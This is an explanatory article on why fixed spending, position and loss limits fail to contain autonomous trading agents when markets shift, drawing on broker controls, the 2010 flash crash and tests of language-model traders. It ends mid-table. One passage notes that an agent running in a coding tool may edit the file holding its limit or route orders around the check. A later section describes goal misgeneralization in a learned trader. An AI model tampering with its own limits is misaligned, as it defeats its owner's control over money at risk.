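# Distributional shift and the failure of fixed permission limits in autonomous trading agents

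## What limits do trading agents work under, and what is a distributional shift?

A trading agent is software that reads market information, chooses trades and places orders without a human approving each one. Banks and trading firms have run such programs for decades. During 2026, several retail brokers also opened their systems to trading agents, usually ones that use a large language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude) to choose trades.

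A trading agent's owner, or whoever gives it access to a market, normally sets limits on it in advance, such as the most it may spend on one order, the most it may lose in a day, and which assets it may trade. A fixed limit is one that does not change with market conditions. Whoever sets it assumes a usual size of daily price move, a usual number of buyers and sellers, and a certain level of trading ability in the agent. When the market changes, the agent can obey every limit and still expose its owner to losses the limits were meant to prevent.

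### Kinds of trading agent

The oldest agents follow rules written by a programmer, such as "sell if the average price of the last 20 days falls below the average of the last 100". The same input always produces the same order, and someone reading the code can work out beforehand what the program might do. The numbers in the rules, however, usually come from fitting past prices.

An agent trained by reinforcement learning learns its trading rule instead of following a written one. It tries actions in a simulated or historical market and receives a reward after each, equal to profit less costs and often reduced by a penalty for risk. It then adjusts its policy, the function that turns its observations into actions, to increase the total reward. The finished policy is a set of numerical weights, and reading them reveals little about what the agent would do in a market unlike the training data.

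To build an agent on a large language model, a developer takes an existing model and adds instructions in ordinary language and a set of tools, which are functions the model can call to fetch a price or place an order. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, describes these systems as a loop of perception, memory, reasoning and execution, with the results of each trade feeding into later decisions. Developers can also combine kinds of agent, for example by having a language model write a rule-based strategy that ordinary code then runs.

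Zhu and Cai (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets*, call a prompted workflow reinforcement learning only if it has an explicit learning objective over a sequence of decisions, and they count tool use as autonomy only if someone has documented a delegation of authority. Authority means what the agent may do at a given moment, as distinct from what it is technically able to do. A model with a working connection to a broker can trade, but its limits determine how much of that ability it may use.

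### From a price to a trade

*Agentic Trading overview*, a help page from the US retail broker Robinhood, gives sample instructions, including one to buy $100 of a stock called ROAR every time its price drops 2% or more in a day. Tracing that order shows where a limit can apply.

The agent first calls a tool that returns the current price and the previous close. Suppose these are $48.80 and $50, a fall of 2.4%, so the condition holds. For this instruction the decision is then trivial. An agent managing a whole portfolio has more to work out, and Zhu and Cai write that step as

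$$w_t^* = \pi(z_t, \tilde{w}_{t-1}, c_t)$$

where $z_t$ is the agent's summary of the information available at time $t$, $\tilde{w}_{t-1}$ is what it already holds, $c_t$ is the set of constraints, and the policy $\pi$ turns all three into target holdings $w_t^*$. The order is the difference between the target and the current holdings. A fixed limit inside $c_t$ keeps its value however far $z_t$ moves.

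The next step is the pre-trade check. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists one tool that simulates an order and returns warnings, and another that places it. If the customer has asked to approve trades, the order waits for that approval. The broker checks that the agent may use the account and that the account can cover the order, then passes the order to an exchange or to a trading firm that fills retail orders. That venue runs its own checks and matches the order with a seller. The agent then receives a report of the fill, meaning the shares bought and the price paid.

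All this takes time, and the price keeps moving. Zhu and Cai list this delay among the ways a good forecast loses its value, because a correct order may fill after the signal behind it has decayed. By the time the $100 purchase goes through, ROAR may be back at $50, or at $45.

### What fixed limits hold constant

Fixed limits differ in the quantity they hold still and in what a computer must know to apply them.

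| Limit | What it holds constant | What the check needs |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted assets | The list of things the agent may trade | The asset's name |
| Order size | The largest single order | The order, and a price if the cap is in money |
| Position value | The most money in one asset | Holdings and a current price |
| Leverage | The ratio of total positions to the owner's own capital | All holdings, debts and current prices |
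| Daily loss | The fall in account value at which trading stops | The account's value at the start of the day and now |
| Stop-loss distance | The fall from the purchase price that triggers a sale | The purchase price and the latest price |
| Order rate | The most orders in a second or a minute | A clock and a count |
| Price collar | The widest gap between an order's price and a reference price | A reliable reference price |
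| Account balance | The money within the agent's reach | The account's ledger |

Apart from asset lists and caps on the order rate, most limits on trading agents depend on market prices, which are least reliable when markets are in trouble.

Some limits also don't cap what their names suggest. A stop-loss sets how far the price can fall before a sale begins, but it doesn't cap the loss, because an ordinary stop order, once triggered, sells at whatever price is available. A daily loss limit can halt new trades while open positions keep losing money. The account balance is the firmest limit for an agent that only buys shares with cash, because the agent can't lose more than that balance. Borrowing and short selling (selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price) remove that guarantee, and Robinhood warns customers that certain complex options strategies can lose more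 than the original investment.

### Where a limit takes effect

An owner can write a limit into the model's prompt, the code around the model, or the brokerage account's settings. Exchanges add limits of their own. The same numerical limit gives very different protection depending on where it is set.

A limit written in a prompt, such as "Never spend more than $500 a day", makes an overspending order less likely but can't block one. If the model misreads the sentence, or gives more weight to something it has read since, nothing stops the order from reaching the market. Finder, a financial comparison site, describes Lobstar Wilde, a crypto trading bot that an OpenAI employee built in February 2026, funded with $50,000 and instructed to "make no mistakes". Within three days of going live, the bot tried to send a stranger a small tip and instead sent its entire holdings, worth about a quarter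 of a million dollars by the bot's own account.

Code around the model can enforce limits better. An ordinary program can reject any proposed order above a set size, regardless of the model's reasoning. But this code often runs on the owner's computer, where the agent may be able to tamper with it. Robinhood's list of compatible platforms includes Claude Code and Codex, which are tools for writing and running software. An agent of that sort may be able to edit the file that holds its limit, or reach the broker by a route that skips the check.

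An agent cannot change a limit that the broker enforces. The crypto exchange Coinbase, for example, checks the customer's approval on every call an agent makes, and separates permission to read balances and prices from permission to place orders or move funds. An agent with only read access cannot trade, even if it reasons that it should.

Exchanges can reject orders with absurd prices, reject excessive messages, and pause trading. But they cannot apply an owner's daily loss limit, because they have no record of what the owner holds elsewhere.

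### The limits on retail agents

In May 2026, Robinhood began letting customers connect their own agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that links AI models to outside services. Customers had opened more than 70,000 agent accounts by early July, according to The Information. By 29 September more than 150,000 customers had one, Robinhood (2026) announced when it unveiled a version built into its own app. Customers held more than $250 million in these accounts, or roughly $1,700 for each customer in the September count, according to the latest figure, from the company's 27 October earnings call, which 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026) carries in Chinese translation. Agent accounts are still a tiny part of Robinhood's business, which had 28.9 million funded customers and $383 billion of assets at the end of October (Robinhood, 2026).

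Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, wrote that agents were transacting on the platform nearly 30 million times a day. Robinhood's own announcement counts all uses of its tools, including price lookups, so that figure may not be a count of trades.

Robinhood limits trading agents mainly by account. An agent connected through MCP can read the balances, positions and order history of all the customer's accounts, but it can trade only in the one opened for it. In the in-app version, the customer must approve each trade unless they switch this requirement off. Roberts reports that customers can also cap how much the agent trades at a time. Robinhood at first let agents buy shares but not sell short, and it has since widened the list of permitted assets. The company also warns that AI-driven strategies "may perform poorly under certain market conditions" and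 may be hard to stop in real time.

At launch in June, Coinbase let an agent work either in an isolated portfolio or in the customer's main account, and promised to add spending rules later. Its listed guardrails now include maximum trade sizes and daily limits. Coinbase values an order when it is submitted, without fees, so a market order (one that accepts the going price) can cost more than the estimate that passed the check. A customer who wants an exact cap has to specify the amount to spend. If a limit applies and Coinbase cannot value the order, it refuses the order. Spend limits do not cover orders that close a position, exits attached to an order in advance, or conversions and transfers between the customer's own portfolios. The exemption for closing orders is sensible, because a cap that blocked sales could trap the owner in a falling asset.

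Arrangements vary among other services. Finder compared the published disclosures of five services and found that all of them leave the risk of a bad trade with the customer. At Public, the customer approves each agent before it goes live. At SoFi, the customer sets trading rules in advance and can test them on historical data. Webull connects the agent to the customer's primary account, and its disclosures don't mention a separate account. Circle's *Agent Wallets*, for agents that make payments as well as trades, offers daily or monthly spending limits and lists of permitted addresses.

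These controls are amounts, lists and account boundaries. A $500 cap is $500 on a quiet Tuesday in August and $500 in a crash.

### Pre-trade rules for firms

Professional firms must follow legal requirements as well as their own settings. In the United States, the 2010 market access rule (Rule 15c3-5) of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers direct access to one. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* explains that these brokers' controls must address erroneous orders, duplicate orders, and orders that exceed pre-set total thresholds for credit and capital. The rule is meant to protect the broker's own finances and also, in words quoted by Seward & Kissel, "the stability of the financial system". The European Union's counterpart, a set of technical standards called RTS 6, is more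 specific. It requires firms that trade by algorithm to have price collars, maximum order values and volumes, a cap on messages, and a throttle that disables a strategy after a set number of repetitions until a member of staff turns it back on. Firms must also adjust their market and credit risk limits as price and liquidity levels alter the impact of their orders. The European rules therefore already require some limits to move with the market, but firms choose the method.

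### Distributional shift

Three terms describe the state of a market. Volatility is the standard deviation of returns over a stated period. If a share's daily returns have a standard deviation of 1%, its daily volatility is 1%. If each day's return is also independent of the last, its annual volatility is about 16% (1% times the square root of 252, the number of trading days in a year). Liquidity is how much someone can trade quickly without moving the price much. Two common signs are the gap between the best buying and selling prices and the quantity on offer near them. A regime is a period in which volatility, liquidity and correlation (the tendency of assets to move together) behave roughly the same way. Regimes have no official start or end, and people mostly draw the boundaries afterwards.

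A distributional shift is a difference between the data on which developers trained or tested an agent and the data it meets in use. Write $x$ for what the agent observes and $y$ for what happens next. Their joint distribution splits into two parts:

$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$$

Here $P(x)$ is how often each kind of observation occurs and $P(y \mid x)$ is how likely each outcome is to follow a given observation, and either can change.

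The inputs changed on 20 April 2020, when a US crude oil futures contract settled at about minus $37 a barrel. Its price had never been negative before. An agent trained on the contract's history had no examples of negative prices, and code that assumed a positive price could fail outright. Statisticians call a change in the input distribution $P(x)$ alone covariate shift.

In the other case, often called concept drift, the inputs look familiar but lead to a different outcome. For most of the two decades before 2022, US government bonds tended to rise when shares fell, so an agent could learn to buy bonds to offset losses on shares. In 2022, inflation and rising interest rates pushed both down together. The relation between inputs and outcomes can also weaken gradually. Zhu and Cai cite evidence that the early advantage of hedge funds marketed as using AI can fade as the technology spreads.

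The agent's own trading can also change the data. A backtest replays a strategy on past prices, which the strategy's orders cannot change, but a live order can use up the best offers and move the price. A single $100 purchase of ROAR would have no noticeable effect. If 150,000 agents held the same instruction, the same 2% fall would trigger $15 million of buying at once, which could exceed a normal day's trade in a small company's shares. Roberts raises a related possibility, so far hypothetical, that agents could move into or out of an asset together.

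A change of regime and a distributional shift often coincide, but either can occur alone. If an agent was trained on both calm and violent markets, a crash may resemble its training data and so change the regime without causing a distributional shift. An owner can also cause a shift in a steady market by adding to the list of permitted assets. Zhu and Cai point out that a test on shares cannot validate a strategy for perpetual futures (contracts without an expiry date), because perpetual futures involve funding payments, margin and sudden forced liquidation. Robinhood has introduced perpetual futures for its customers, and its chief executive, Vlad Tenev, told investors on the October call that the company would keep adding asset classes for agents.

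Language models can recall financial facts from before their training ended, and in a backtest on that period the recall looks like forecasting, according to research that Zhu and Cai review. The agent can't recall future prices, so it meets a distributional shift on its first day of live trading even if the market has not changed. Basic testing practice is also uneven. Xia and colleagues examined the evaluations of 80 trading systems in detail and found that consistent time-based data splits were reported for 50 and explicit transaction costs for 47. An owner who sets a generous limit based on a backtest may be relying on more skill than the agent ever had.

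### Missing, broken and ill-fitting limits

When an agent loses far more than its owner expected, its limits may have failed in one of three ways, each of which needs a different fix.

A trading agent may lack a limit it needs. Lobstar Wilde was instructed to be careful but evidently had no effective cap on transfer size. Such a cap would have contained the mistake.

An existing limit can still be broken, as happened at Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, on 1 August 2012. A technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers in the firm's order-routing system. Orders that reached that server activated an old function that could no longer register when an order was complete, so it kept sending more. In about 45 minutes, Knight traded more than 397 million shares. According to the SEC order quoted by Courthouse News, it ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted holdings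 in 80 stocks and $3.15 billion of short positions in 74 others, and it lost over $460 million.

Knight had capital thresholds, but its risk-monitoring tool was not linked to order entry, so crossing a threshold did not stop orders, as Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* explains. According to Finance Magnates, the SEC also charged that the account receiving the trades was not linked to the automated controls on Knight's overall exposure. The SEC found that an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that referred to an error before the market opened, and that Knight did not act on them that day. These failures were not caused by a market shift. Knight's orders did move prices, taking the shares of one small company from $3.50 to $14.76, but only after the failure had begun. Working controls would have reduced the loss even if they had been set for an ordinary day.

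A limit may also be present, connected and obeyed, but no longer fit the market. Suppose an owner caps the agent's holding of ROAR at $5,000 when the share typically moves 1% a day, or $50 on a full position. Then the company's prospects come into doubt, the typical daily move grows to 6%, or $300, and most of the usual buyers withdraw. The agent still holds $5,000 of ROAR or less, every order passes every check, the logs contain no breach, and an engineer checking the controls would find no fault.

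## Why does the same limit allow more risk when the market changes?

A $5,000 cap on ROAR limits how much of the stock an agent can hold. The owner's possible loss also depends on how far the price moves in a day and how long the agent needs to find buyers, and the cap has no effect on either.

### From position to loss

Risk managers often describe the danger of a position by its value at risk (VaR), the loss it should exceed only with a stated small probability over a stated period. A common approximation for a probability of 1% is

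$$\text{loss at 99\% confidence} = 2.33 \times \text{position} \times \text{daily volatility} \times \sqrt{\text{days needed to exit}}$$

The 2.33 comes from the normal distribution (the bell curve), in which 1% of outcomes fall more than 2.33 standard deviations below the average. The square root adjusts volatility for the length of the period, as in the conversion from daily to annual volatility, and again assumes that each day's return is independent of the last.

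The number of days needed to sell a position depends on liquidity. A seller who wants to avoid pushing the price down might sell no more than a tenth of each day's trading volume. If $50 million of the asset changes hands daily, a $10 million position takes two days to sell. If daily trading shrinks to $10 million, the same position takes ten days.

Suppose an agent has a cap of $10 million and uses all of it. With daily volatility of 1% and a two-day exit, the formula gives

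$$2.33 \times \$10\text{m} \times 0.01 \times \sqrt{2} \approx \$0.33\text{m}$$

Then the market turns. Volatility rises to 4% and the exit takes ten days:

$$2.33 \times \$10\text{m} \times 0.04 \times \sqrt{10} \approx \$2.9\text{m}$$

The possible loss is now nine times as large, though the agent has not breached any limit. Higher volatility multiplies the loss by 4, and the slower exit multiplies it by about 2.2. To bring the possible loss back to $0.33 million, the owner would have to cut the cap to about $2.3 million, a position the agent could sell in 2.3 days at $1 million a day. Limits that rescale with volatility make this kind of cut.

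The formula assumes the agent holds the whole position until the last day and then sells everything. If the agent sells at an even pace instead, both figures fall by about 42%, to $0.19 million and $1.7 million, but the second is still nine times the first. The formula also assumes that returns follow a normal distribution. Real markets produce extreme moves more often than that, so the estimates are probably too low. Even if the estimates were correct, the loss should exceed them one time in a hundred.

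Finally, the formula ignores how the agent's own selling moves the price. In *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023) describe a rule of thumb that the price moves by the daily volatility times the square root of the order's share of daily volume. Selling $10 million would move the price by about 0.45% in the calm market (1% times the square root of 0.2) and by 4% in the troubled one, again about nine times as much.

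### Correlation

An owner might spread the $10 million over five assets, with a cap of $2 million on each. How much this helps depends on correlation, which is 0 for assets that move independently and 1 for assets that move in lockstep. If $n$ equal positions each have volatility $\sigma$ and every pair has correlation $\rho$, the volatility of the whole portfolio is

$$\sigma_p = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}}$$

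With five positions and a correlation of 0.1, this comes to $0.53\sigma$, so spreading the money roughly halves the risk. At a correlation of 0.9 it comes to $0.96\sigma$, which removes almost all of that benefit. The portfolio is then 1.8 times as risky as before, although each asset is equally volatile and each position is still $2 million.

These effects multiply. In the calm market, the diversified portfolio has a 99% loss of about $0.17 million. If volatility, exit time and correlation all worsen as above, the loss rises to $2.8 million, 16 times as much. They tend to worsen together because investors who need cash in a crisis sell many assets at once.

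A hedged portfolio, by contrast, becomes riskier when the correlation between its holdings and its short positions falls. Suppose an agent holds $5 million of one bank's shares and has sold short $5 million of another's, expecting the first to do better. If the correlation between the two drops from 0.9 to 0.1, the risk triples. Net exposure (holdings minus short positions) is zero in both cases, so a limit on it allows both.

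### Price gaps

A stop-loss applies to the price itself, but it doesn't guarantee the price at which the shares sell. Suppose the agent buys ROAR at $50 with a stop 2% lower, at $49. After the market closes, the company announces poor results, and the next morning's first trade is at $47. The stop triggers correctly and the shares sell at $47, a loss of 6%. On a $5,000 position, the owner loses $300 instead of the planned $100. The agent could use a stop-limit order instead, which sells only at or above a chosen price, but with the shares at $47 the order might not fill, and the agent would still hold them as the price fell.

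Prices can also jump while the market is open. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), by an SEC official who worked on the investigation, reports that shares in Procter & Gamble, one of the largest US companies, were down 23% in one minute and 36% at their low in the next. They then rose by more than 25% within five minutes. A stop-loss that filled near the low would have made a temporary loss permanent.

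Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) note in *The Flash Crash* that shares of Accenture, a consulting firm, traded at $39.98 at 2:46 p.m. and at one cent at 2:49. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40, and many of these trades came from retail customers. Exchanges later cancelled them, but a customer whose stop-loss order had filled 40% down had to accept the price.

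### Accumulation

A cap on each order does not limit the total an agent can spend. An agent limited to $500 per order that buys once a minute throughout the 390-minute US trading day ends up with $195,000 of shares. This can happen even if the agent is working properly, because its instructions may be ambiguous. If it is told to buy $100 of ROAR "every time" the price drops 2% or more in a day, and it checks the price every minute, it might treat each check as a new occasion to buy. On most days the ambiguity would make no difference, but if ROAR opened 3% down and stayed there all day, the agent would spend $39,000.

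A cap on the total position catches this if the total includes pending orders and the positions of all the owner's agents. An agent holding $9 million under a $10 million cap might send three orders of $1 million before it receives the first fill report. If the check counts only completed trades, all three pass and the agent ends up with $12 million. Likewise, an owner who runs five agents, each with a $10 million cap, may have $50 million in one asset.

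The risk that an order-size limit allows also depends on how often orders are placed. *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (2018) simulates a distressed seller, varying its maximum order size, as a share of recent volume, and the average time between its orders. Crashes become more likely as orders get larger or closer together. For each interval, there is an order size below which crashes almost never happen, so a size cap tested at one pace may be too loose at a faster one.

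In the simulated market of *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), selling 120,000 shares over ten minutes lowers the price by 2.6%, while selling 220,000 over five minutes lowers it by 9.2%. The second sale is less than twice as large but almost four times as fast. The simulated bargain hunters buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below the share's underlying value, so the price has to fall further for them to keep up with faster selling.

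Real sellers often limit themselves to a share of each market's trading. In January 2008 the French bank Société Générale discovered that its trader Jérôme Kerviel had built up unauthorised positions, and it sold €50 billion of stock index futures to close them. The bank said that its sales made up no more than 8% of turnover on any one exchange and so had no serious effect on prices. Kyle and Obizhaeva treat Europe's exchanges as a single market, because investors trade across all of them. On that basis the sales came to 27.7% of an average day's volume, and their model predicts a price fall of 10.8%, close to the actual fall of 9.4%. This doesn't prove that the sales caused the fall, since share prices were falling worldwide and the bank pointed out that markets where it had sold nothing fell too. But a limit of 8% on each of several linked exchanges allows more selling in total than a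 limit of 8% on one exchange.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The best-known case of a trading rule that stopped fitting the market began at 2:32 p.m. Eastern time on 6 May 2010, when investors were already nervous about Greek debt. A US mutual fund group, which journalists later identified as Waddell & Reed, started to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect the shares it held against losses. An E-mini is a futures contract worth $50 times the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), and the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *The Flash Crash*, a separate study by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes it at length.

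The seller's algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". Rules like this are a common precaution because they keep the seller a small part of the market and slow the selling when trading is thin. But they also depend on heavy trading being a sign of many buyers, which wasn't true that afternoon. The table compares trading volumes from CME Group, which owns the exchange, with Berman's figures for all the buy orders waiting there.

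| Eastern time | Contracts traded | 9% of volume, per minute | Buy orders waiting at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:30–2:35 | 73,880 | 1,330 | Under 50,000 |
| 2:35–2:40 | 161,723 | 2,910 | No figure |
| 2:40–2:45 | 247,653 | 4,460 | 15,000 |
| 2:45–2:50 | 276,094 | 4,970 | About 1,000 |

That morning, buy orders totaled about 100,000 contracts. By 2:45 almost all of them were gone, while the algorithm's target pace had more than tripled. At that pace, the algorithm would have used up buy orders for 1,000 contracts in about 12 seconds if no new buyers had arrived.

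Much of the extra volume came from traders reselling the same contracts to one another. Kirilenko and colleagues studied intermediaries, the accounts that buy from one trader and sell to another within the day. These accounts' combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts, so they could not absorb a sale of 75,000 and had to resell most of what they bought. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, high-frequency traders (firms whose computers trade very fast and hold positions briefly) traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Every resale counted as volume, which allowed the algorithm to sell more.

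*Market Microstructure Knowledge Needed for Controlling an Intra-Day Trading Process* (2013) quantifies this feedback. To be 9% of the market, the algorithm has to sell 9 contracts for every 91 that others trade. Intermediaries keep a fraction $q$ of what they buy and offset the rest by selling shares, and the selling pressure then returns to the futures market. Each round trip brings back $(1-q)^2$ of the previous amount as new trading. If $q$ is 0.1, 81% returns each time, and a sale of 100 contracts eventually produces about 426 contracts of further volume without any new investors. The algorithm must then sell another 42 contracts to keep its 9% share.

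Between 2:40 and 2:45 the E-mini fell by 5.12%. Its daily volatility over the previous month had been 1.07%, according to Kyle and Obizhaeva, so the price fell almost five daily standard deviations in five minutes. If daily returns were normally distributed, a one-day fall that large would happen less than once in 4,000 years. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price recovered within about ten minutes.

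The algorithm finished at about 2:51, after roughly 20 minutes. Two other sales of similar size in the preceding months had taken five and six hours. The CFTC and SEC staff found that the same firm had made one of those earlier sales, using a combination of manual trading and algorithms that took account of price and time as well as volume.

Some ordinary warning signs were missing. Berman reports that the number of orders close to the current price stayed stable for most of the afternoon, and that the gap between the best buying and selling prices stayed narrow even as the market fell. The number of orders further from the current price did decline. An agent that checked only the best prices before each order would have found little wrong. The day after the official report, CME Group (2010) said that the exchange's controls, including its limits on order size and its price bands, "operated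 as designed".

### How much did the order cause?

CME Group also disputed the seller's role. The 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of that day's E-mini volume, and the seller accounted for less than 5% of all sales in the steepest three and a half minutes. More than half of its selling came while prices were rising. The official figures support that last point. The algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before 2:45, or 2,700 a minute, and the other 40,000 over the next six minutes or so, or 6,700 a minute. It seems to have fallen behind its 9% target during the plunge and caught up later, so its fastest selling cannot have caused the fall.

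Berman replied that critics were looking for too direct a link. He said the order changed how other traders behaved, and that this effect took several minutes to spread through the market. His explanation is plausible, but it makes the order's contribution hard to measure, since nobody can observe what the market would have done that afternoon without it.

Kyle and Obizhaeva estimated the effect of a sale this large by extrapolating from about 400,000 orders in individual US shares. Their model predicts that the sale would lower the price by 0.61% at a normal pace. The conventional assumption that selling 1% of a market lowers its price by 1% implies a fall of only 0.03%. The actual fall was 5.12%, about eight times the model's prediction, and they suspect that the speed of the sale accounts for much of the difference. If the temporary effect grows in proportion to the pace of selling, a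 sale 15 times faster than normal would lower the price by about 9%, which is more than it actually fell. They call this part of their discussion speculative, and the two estimates are too far apart to settle how much of the fall came from the order.

Another explanation was manipulation. In 2015 the US government alleged that Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, had contributed to the crash by spoofing, which means misleading other traders with orders one intends to cancel. Aldrich and colleagues examined the order book millisecond by millisecond and judged it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash, because the suspicious orders were far from the current price, where imbalances had little or no relation to later price moves. They found that the data were consistent with the official explanation, a large sale carried out badly in a fragile market. They also found growing delays in the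 reported prices of a fund that tracks the S&P 500, starting at about the same time as the crash, but could not tell whether the delays were a cause or a symptom.

According to Kirilenko and colleagues, the relation between high-frequency traders' trades and price changes was the same during the crash as on the three days before, although many people blamed these traders. As far as the data show, their programs had not malfunctioned or switched strategy, but the market could no longer absorb the selling.

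Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The flash crash*, put more weight on a failure of arbitrage between markets. Normally, when E-minis become cheap relative to a fund that tracks the same index, arbitrageurs buy the contracts and sell the fund, so a futures seller can indirectly reach buyers in the stock market. On 6 May, this arbitrage broke down shortly before the crash. They call their evidence suggestive, and Yueshen writes in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that the true cause is still unknown.

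The explanations differ on how much the seller harmed the market, but the sale was also expensive for the seller. With the link broken, it could sell only to buyers in the futures market, where at one point contracts were offered at more than 1% below the bid for the equivalent fund. Menkveld and Yueshen estimate the extra cost at between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, about 2.4% to 5.6% of the order's value. According to CME Group, the algorithm had stayed below 9% of volume over the whole sale.

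## Why do agents choose badly in unfamiliar markets without breaking a rule?

A $5,000 cap on ROAR allows more risk in a volatile market even if the agent trades as well as before. But the agent's skill, like the cap, came from past data, so the same change that makes the cap too loose can also make the agent's choices worse. Limits on size and loss don't measure skill, so the agent can choose badly without breaking them.

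### Outside the training data

Reinforcement learning can correct only the choices that come up in training. Suppose ROAR never fell more than 3% in a day during that period. Training then adjusts the agent's response to a 1% fall thousands of times but never its response to a 12% fall. The policy still produces an output after a 12% fall, but that output depends on how the fitted function happens to extrapolate beyond the training data. Two agents trained from different random starting weights may therefore make the same trades on every ordinary day but different trades after a 12% fall.

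The output can also look very certain. Many policies finish by turning scores for the possible actions into probabilities. With two actions, buying and selling, the usual formula is

$$P(\text{buy}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

where $d$ is the score for buying minus the score for selling. Suppose ROAR usually bounced back after small dips, so that training set $d$ to half the size of the fall in percent. After a 2% fall, $d$ is 1 and the probability of buying is 73%. After a 12% fall, $d$ is 6 and the probability is 99.8%. A fall that large may mean the company is failing, and the agent has no experience of one, yet its output is far more confident than on any day in its training. Real policies use more inputs and more complicated functions, but in many common neural networks the scores also keep growing along straight lines far from the training data.

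A policy can also depend on a signal that never had any predictive value. If a developer screens 1,000 worthless signals with a test that wrongly accepts 5% of them, about 50 will pass, and the agent will trade on them. Other signals are real but hold in only one regime. Before 2022, for example, bonds tended to rise when shares fell. A developer with data from a single regime can't tell these signals from ones that last.

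### Lost competence and wrong aims

An agent that bought US government bonds in 2022 to offset losses on shares had a sensible aim but was no longer competent, because its method had stopped working. An agent can also stay competent but pursue an aim that matched its owner's only in the training market. AI safety researchers call this second failure goal misgeneralization.

Suppose an agent is allowed to sell put options, which work like insurance: the seller collects a premium now and pays the buyer if a share falls below a set price. The sales bring in $100 a month, but in one month out of 100, on average, a crash costs the seller $15,000. Over the long run, the seller loses an average of $50 a month. But five years of monthly data have a 55% chance (0.99^60) of containing no crash. In such data the strategy earns a steady $100 every month, so it scores very highly on a reward equal to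 profit less a penalty for risk. The agent learns to collect premiums, which in a calm market is the same as making money for its owner. When investors become nervous, premiums rise, and the agent sells more options just as payouts become more likely.

An agent that has lost competence, like the bond buyer, tends to incur scattered losses and wasted fees. The option seller may instead make steady profits for years before one very large loss, and because it is still good at finding premiums, it will probably trade up to its limits. Retraining on recent data might help the bond buyer, but more data from calm months would only strengthen the option seller's tendency to sell options.

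### Learned traders in rising and falling markets

In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested reinforcement-learning and language-model traders on US shares from 2004 to 2024. Their testing system, FINSABER, picks stocks from the historical membership of the S&P 500, including companies that later left the stock market, and gives each strategy only information from before the test period. They scored strategies mainly by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the interest on cash, divided by the volatility of returns.

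With five randomly chosen stocks in each period, buying and holding returned 6.7% a year. The four reinforcement-learning algorithms returned between 1.4% and 3.7%, while ARIMA, a decades-old statistical forecasting method, returned 6.9%. The learned policies' performance also depended heavily on the kind of stock. PPO (proximal policy optimization) had a Sharpe ratio of 0.51 on low-volatility stocks and 0.18 on the random ones. Part of that gap comes from the stocks, since buying and holding also had a higher ratio on low-volatility stocks (0.70) than on random ones (0.32). The figures also don't isolate the effect of a shift, because an algorithm's training data could include several market regimes. An experiment that trained a policy only on calm years and tested it only on volatile ones would measure that effect more directly.

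The results for language models are easier to interpret by market regime. Li, Kim and colleagues define bull and bear years as those in which the S&P 500 rose or fell, respectively, by at least 20%. FinMem and FinAgent are published trading agents built on language models.

| Strategy | Sharpe ratio in bull years | Sharpe ratio in bear years |
|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 0.61 | −0.28 |
| FinAgent | 0.12 | −0.38 |
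| FinMem | −0.19 | −0.97 |

Both agents took too little risk when prices rose and too much when they fell. But the evidence behind the bear-year column is thin, because 2008 appears to be the only bear year in the period by that definition; 2022 narrowly missed the 20% mark.

*StockBench* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models over a shorter and more recent period. It gave 13 language models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi-K2, $100,000 each to trade 20 large US stocks in a simulation, and compared their results with holding equal amounts of each stock. Every model did worse than holding in a downturn from January to April 2025, and better than holding as prices rose from May to August. The two studies' results therefore conflict for rising markets but agree for falling ones, when an owner most needs the agent to be competent.

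The rankings also changed between the two periods. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, moved from last to first, while Kimi-K2 stayed fairly steady. Some of that jump may be due to chance. In the main test, from March to June 2025, GPT-OSS-120B's return had a standard deviation of 3.9 percentage points across identical runs, and the best and worst of the 13 models were only 5.3 points apart. The simulation also left out trading costs, which would have lowered the most active models' returns.

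### Live contests

The startup Nof1 runs Alpha Arena, a series of contests in which language models trade real money. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the first season, in October and November 2025, when six models received $10,000 each to trade crypto perpetual futures. Every two or three minutes, each model received the same prompt and fresh numerical data, but no news, no explicit information about the market regime and no record of its own earlier actions. ForkLog, a crypto news site, reported the final balances.

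Nof1 then moved eight models to US technology stocks for four two-week contests, according to a Bloomberg report in ThinkAdvisor (2026). HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) gives results for ten models that traded on live data, mainly in currencies. Klement's *AI cannot pick stocks* describes a test at Tsinghua University in which ten models managed portfolios of Chinese shares.

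| Test | Market and period | Overall result | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, first season | Crypto futures, October–November 2025 | 2 of 6 models made a profit | Qwen3-Max, +22% | GPT-5, −59% |
| Alpha Arena, stocks | US technology shares, from late November 2025 | 6 of 32 results were profitable | Grok 4.20 | No figure |
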